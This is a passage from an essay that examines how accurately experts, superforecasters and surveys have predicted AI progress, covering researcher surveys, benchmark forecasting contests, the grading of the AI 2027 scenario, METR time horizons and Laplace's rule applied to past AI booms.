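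The comparison with non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error, as Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column for "expert authority", which described how someone had arrived at a prediction, not whether they were an expert. An AI researcher who gave an argument or a model for a date therefore counted as a non-expert, while an outsider who relied on what experts thought could count as an expert. I. J. Good, Hans Moravec and Rodney Brooks each appeared in both groups, and Brad Darrach, the Life journalist whose quotation Minsky denied, was counted as an expert.

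Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake. Armstrong then recounted the predictions by the kind of person who had made them:

| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups' predictions differ a good deal, although some groups contain very few. Researchers working on AGI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose a date 10 to 25 years away. This may be because people who think a goal is close are more likely to make it their career, rather than because AGI researchers knew more. In *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), AI Impacts guesses that this kind of selection can make a median date about two decades too early, and that optimists' greater tendency to publish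 makes it earlier still, by less than a decade.

The misread column did not affect the finding that experts disagree widely. If two people give dates fifty years apart, at least one of them is wrong by 25 years or more. Armstrong and Sotala's result on the "Maes-Garreau law" also stands. This is the suspicion that people predict human-level AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could test fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected life.

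The predictions also still cluster around twenty years out, but this is only weak evidence of a habit, since people could choose similar dates for good reasons. The resemblance to failed predictions is even weaker evidence, because a prediction could fail by 2012 only if its date had passed by then, so the failed group excludes nearly all long-range predictions.

### Few circles of forecasters

Muehlhauser warns against reading much into any pattern in these predictions, because most of them came from a few social circles. He sorted the 65 individual forecasts in a later version of the collection into four categories: 5 by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by a close group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012, and 29 others. The 29 is probably a slip for 19, because the four numbers add up to 75, and Muehlhauser also writes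 that the first three categories make up about 70% of the forecasts, which matches 46 out of 65.

The search may have favoured these circles. Contractors working with MIRI assembled the collection, MIRI had created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews, and one of the futurists had co-founded MIRI. People who knew more machine learning researchers might have found quite different forecasts.

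Friends who discuss a question for years also tend to make the same mistakes. If r is the correlation between the errors of any two people in a group of n, the average of their forecasts is only as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the 18 futurists' errors had a correlation of 0.5, an invented figure, they would count as about two independent forecasters (18 ÷ 9.5). Surveying everyone in a profession avoids relying on those who happened to publish, though colleagues can still share errors.

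### Asking the researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, and her colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. About a fifth of them, 352 people, replied. They estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems, and when it would reach human-level intelligence.

The blogger Scott Alexander graded the milestones in 2023 and reported in *Through a Glass Darkly* that six had come earlier than the median forecast and six later, with others on time. Only one miss fell outside the researchers' 90% range. They had been almost sure that AI would have beaten people at the video game Angry Birds by then. According to a 2023 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, games and robotics advanced more slowly than the researchers expected, and language and programming more quickly.

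Alexander was most impressed by the forecast for the high school history essay. The median was 2023, the year in which he judged that AI managed it. But *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) gives 2026 for high school essays, probably because the individual answers were combined differently. By his judgment, then, the same replies produce a forecast that is either exactly right or three years late.

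Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, and 740 researchers replied. When Alexander graded it about a year later, nine milestones had come early. None could have come late yet, because the earliest median date in the survey was 2024. Eight of the 32 milestones had arrived before the date by which the researchers gave them a 10% chance of arriving. If the researchers had judged their own uncertainty well, only about three should ever arrive that early.

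AI had already reached several of these milestones before the survey went out. An AI program had beaten top professionals at poker in 2019, but the median respondent expected this in 2027. ChatGPT reached five more three months after the survey closed, although respondents had expected them to take between four and ten years. Because one product reached all five, they are better evidence of a single large surprise than of five separate ones.

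The second group may have done so much worse because researchers habitually estimated how many years away a solution was instead of predicting a date. In any year, people can say a problem is "about six years off" to mean that it is hard but not hopeless. If researchers had kept to fixed dates, their median dates would not have changed between 2016 and 2022. If they had always given the same number of years, the dates would have moved six years later. The typical date moved three years later, halfway between the two.

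The dates for human-level intelligence have a more basic flaw, which is that researchers gave very different answers to nearly the same question and so probably have no settled view for a survey to measure. In 2016, Grace asked some researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could do so in every occupation. The median answers were 2061 and 2138. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should not be 77 years later than the first. In a larger survey in late 2023, with 2,778 respondents, the dates were 2047 and 2116, still 69 years apart.

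In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, surveyed a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments). It asked when an AI system would be better than a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that such a system arrives before 2100, the median dates were 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress, which it had seen forecasters do before.

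### Too slow on benchmarks

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind. Skilled forecasters predicted the best scores AI would reach within a year on two difficult benchmarks. MMLU consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects, so guessing scores about 25%. MATH consists of problems from high school mathematics contests, on which a small group of computer science students had scored between 40% and 90%.

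| Benchmark | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| MATH | about 7% | about 13% | 50% |

The forecasters had thought it extremely unlikely that any model would pass 20% on MATH. They had reason to be cautious, because the people who built MATH had reported that scores rose very slowly as models grew and had concluded that better algorithms would be necessary. Steinhardt's own forecast was even lower, and he thought most of his colleagues would have predicted a lower score than he did.

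His next forecasts, for July 2023, were much more accurate. The actual scores fell at the 41st percentile of his predicted range for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, both close to the middle. This suggests that a forecaster who has just missed badly can correct for it on a similar question, though one good year could be luck.

In a longer contest, forecasters underestimated some measures of AI progress and overestimated others. In 2019 Open Philanthropy paid the forecasting site Metaculus to run a tournament of 111 questions on AI, with prizes and deadlines from six months to more than six years away. By June 2023, 69 of them had clear answers. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found no bias across all 69 together. But the forecasters expected benchmark scores to rise more slowly than they did, and expected too much growth in computing power and the number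 of research papers, and perhaps slightly too much in economic measures such as share values.

Prieto doubts that all the questions measured what they were meant to, so the results may not show that AI kept improving faster than its influence on the world. Some questions were about the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations rather than AI. Others were about the number of papers in a six-month period, which depends on when conferences set their deadlines. Nearly all the questions also came due before ChatGPT's release or soon after it.

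The forecasts were only modestly useful. On the scale Prieto used, a forecast that treats every possible value as equally likely scores 0. The tournament's average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions of this type on Metaculus, and about 30% of the forecasts scored below 0. Forecasts that were too optimistic tended to be wrong by a wide margin.

The most famous miss was about when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. Systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening so soon, and experts 8.6%. The tournament's 169 participants answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. They argued with each other for four months and had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither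 group changed the other's views much, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

By then, 38 of the questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that both groups gave to what actually happened on the four AI benchmark questions:

| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Experts |
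|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four questions were independent, multiplying each column would give the probability of all four results together:

superforecasters: 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 1 in 32,000

experts: 0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435 × 0.086 ≈ 1 in 500

The results favour the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters', but by much less than the ratio of about 65 to 1 that comes from treating the four questions as independent. Improvements in language models drove all four outcomes, so anyone who misjudged those models would miss on every question.

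The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million, so the forecasters were not cautious about all new technology. Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. The typical member of each group did not beat a simple rule that assumed no change, or one that extended the current trend. Those with better short-range forecasts did not agree on long-range risks, so short-range accuracy is little help in deciding whose forecasts for 2100 to believe.

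The tournament's forecasters also expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost only $100 million to $180 million. GPT-4's training cost had already reached that range by 2023. This error mattered more in practice than a wrong forecast about a medal, because spending on that scale helped make the later results possible.

### The forecasts for 2025

By the end of 2024, most people who followed AI had heard that forecasters kept underestimating AI's benchmark scores. That winter, 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025 in a survey by AI Digest. Epoch AI compared their predictions with what happened. The last column of the table shows how often the outcome fell inside the range a forecaster had considered 80% likely to contain it.

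| Measure | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
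| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The typical forecaster predicted benchmark scores well. Two forecasts were almost exact, while scores rose faster than expected on Cybench and OSWorld and more slowly on SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-bench Verified miss may be due more to the benchmark's flaws than to the models, because faulty tests might have limited even perfect repairs to a score of about 84%, less than the forecast.

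Some of this accuracy came from news that broke while the survey was open. OpenAI announced a model called o3, with a claimed score of about 25% on FrontierMath, up from 2%. Among people who answered before the announcement, the median forecast was well below the eventual result. Those who answered afterwards overreacted slightly, and their median was somewhat above it.

The largest error was in the revenue forecasts, which were too low, whereas the usual complaint is that AI forecasts are hyped. The survey gave respondents an out-of-date starting figure, but that explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Even tripling the correct figure for the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion, would have produced $19.2 billion, far below the actual $30.4 billion.

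They also underestimated a risk. OpenAI rates how much its models could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The median forecaster saw a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise this rating from "medium" to "high" during 2025, which it did. Many respondents had reasoned that a model would struggle to invent a new kind of threat. That was probably right, but OpenAI also raises the rating if a model gives real help to people with basic training.

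The survey's respondents were unrepresentative of the public. Half expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030, and most had heard about the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and posts. Yet respondents with the earliest dates for human-level AI forecast 2025 about as accurately as the others. People who agree on next year's benchmark scores can still disagree about what those scores mean for the rest of the economy.

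The grantmaker Ajeya Cotra, who came third, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review on an online forum, lists several people who were clearly too optimistic about capability. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which the reviewer rated mostly false. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his system would prove theorems as well as he could by the end of the year, and it did not. The AI researcher Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, in 2025. None did, but well-calibrated 60% forecasts fail 40% of the time, so McLau's miss is much weaker evidence of poor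 forecasting than Musk's or Taelin's.

### Grading *AI 2027*

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which, during 2027, AI systems take over AI research and become far more capable than people. Lifland said on the podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the timing was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. They wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed one could be, but knew that each added detail made the whole less likely to come true.

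The scenario was detailed enough to check against events. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* did this and estimated a pace for each measurable prediction, where 1 means exactly as fast as the scenario. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion in April 2025, and in the scenario the leading company reached $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI took six months to reach that figure, in October, so by this simple calculation its pace was about a third.

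Across all the measures, the authors put the pace at about 65%. Carrying that on gives new dates for the scenario's main events, counting from April 2025:

AI takes over coding: 21 months ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months, or late 2027

superintelligence: 33 months ÷ 0.65 ≈ 51 months, or mid-2029

They then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the period to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

The 65% is less reliable than it looks. The authors averaged over categories of prediction; across individual predictions, the mean would have been 75% and the median 84%. They preferred the lower figure because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they considered less important. They also graded their own predictions, though they published the spreadsheet. Most of the descriptive predictions did well, but the authors admit that some were already true when they wrote them.

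AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, would be 85% in mid-2025, but it was 74.5%. AI was also speeding up AI research less than predicted, mainly because the authors now think they overestimated the initial speed-up. Revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, with OpenAI earning at an annual rate of about $20 billion rather than $18 billion. For 2026, AI 2027 predicted that the leading company's revenue would reach $55 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion is equivalent to $68 billion a year.

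The most closely watched comparison uses the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people need for each. It then fits a curve to the results, roughly of this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the model's chance of success is 50%, so h is its 50% horizon. Its 80% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. If b is 1, that is a quarter of h, so a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour. Both horizons describe the difficulty of a task in human time, not how long a model can work unattended.

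Forecasters like this measure because it has no maximum score and has grown fairly steadily. But small differences in the growth rate soon matter. Going from one hour to 120 hours (three working weeks) takes about 6.9 doublings. If the horizon doubles every seven months, roughly the average since 2019, that takes four years. If it doubles every four months, closer to the recent rate, that takes a little over two years.

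The AI Futures Project compared METR's 80% horizon with the trajectory that its own model implied for *AI 2027*, and found that progress was 1.04 times as fast as the model predicted. But the graph published with the scenario contained an error and showed faster growth. Progress was only 0.66 times as fast as that graph showed.

The corrected trajectory implies an 80% horizon of about three working weeks at the end of 2026. Nobody will be able to check this with METR's present tasks, because METR said in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The forecasters have since improved their model, which mainly estimates when a leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to code. The original version relied on METR's horizon to estimate that date. The forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, then reported in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026)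 that they had moved them slightly earlier again.

### What past booms say about this one

None of these scores settles whether general intelligence is near, and many sceptics prefer a simpler argument. Every earlier boom ended without it, so this one probably will too. Laplace's rule of succession turns such a record into a number. After n attempts with s successes:

chance that the next attempt succeeds = (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

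After four booms without a success, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next boom succeeds at (0 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2), or about 17%. The rule starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and each failure makes the high rates less plausible. A 17% chance is low, but not low enough to dismiss.

The number also depends on which booms count as failed attempts:

| Failed attempts | Number | Chance for the next |
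|---|---|---|
| The 1960s only | 1 | 33% |
| The 1960s and 1980s | 2 | 25% |
| The 1930s, 1960s and 1980s | 3 | 20% |
| Those three and the 2010s | 4 | 17% |
| Those four, the 1820s and the 1910s | 6 | 12.5% |

The shortest list is defensible because few experts predicted general intelligence in the 1930s or the 1980s, so those decades shouldn't count as failed attempts to build it. Including the 2010s is also odd, because the language model boom grew directly out of deep learning, and part of the present boom would be treated as evidence against it. Hanson's longer list better suits a different question, whether machines are about to take most jobs.

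The result depends as much on the starting assumption as on the list of booms. Someone applying the rule before the first boom would have put the chance of human-level machines at 1 ÷ 2, or 50%. Another standard assumption, which gives more weight to success rates close to 0 or 1, changes the formula to (s + ½) ÷ (n + 1) and the answer for four booms to 10%.

Counting years avoids arguments about what a boom is. In the 70 years from the Dartmouth workshop to 2026, on most people's definitions, human-level general intelligence did not arrive. The same reasoning gives the chance that it arrives within the next 20:

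20 ÷ (70 + 20 + 1) ≈ 22%

None of these figures account for what the machines can do. Under Laplace's rule, Elektro, which responded to the rhythm of a voice, and GPT-6 Astra, which worked out the rules of unfamiliar games, each count as one failed or pending attempt. People who look at the details of a question usually do better than the rule. Alexander reports that Metaculus forecasts clearly beat it on 1,373 yes-or-no questions that Vasco Grilo studied. They also beat it on the 56 questions about AI, but by a smaller margin.

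The 17% is therefore better used as a starting point, or prior, than as an answer. It corresponds to odds of 1 to 5. If today's evidence is five times as likely when general intelligence is near as when it is far, the odds become even and the probability rises to 50%. Past booms also show which evidence to discount. Impressive demonstrations and confident experts appeared in the 1960s, when general intelligence was far away, so they can't raise the odds much now.

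Forecasters have recently tended to underestimate AI, after overestimating it in earlier decades. In the 1980s, analysts expected the expert systems market to be about ten times as large as it turned out to be, while forecasters in 2025 expected about half the revenue that AI companies went on to earn. The computer chess champion that Simon predicted came thirty years late, but the Olympiad gold medal came well before most forecasters expected it. However, a technology can advance faster than forecast and still stop far short of general intelligence. AlphaGo, for example, mastered Go years before experts expected, but it could only play Go.
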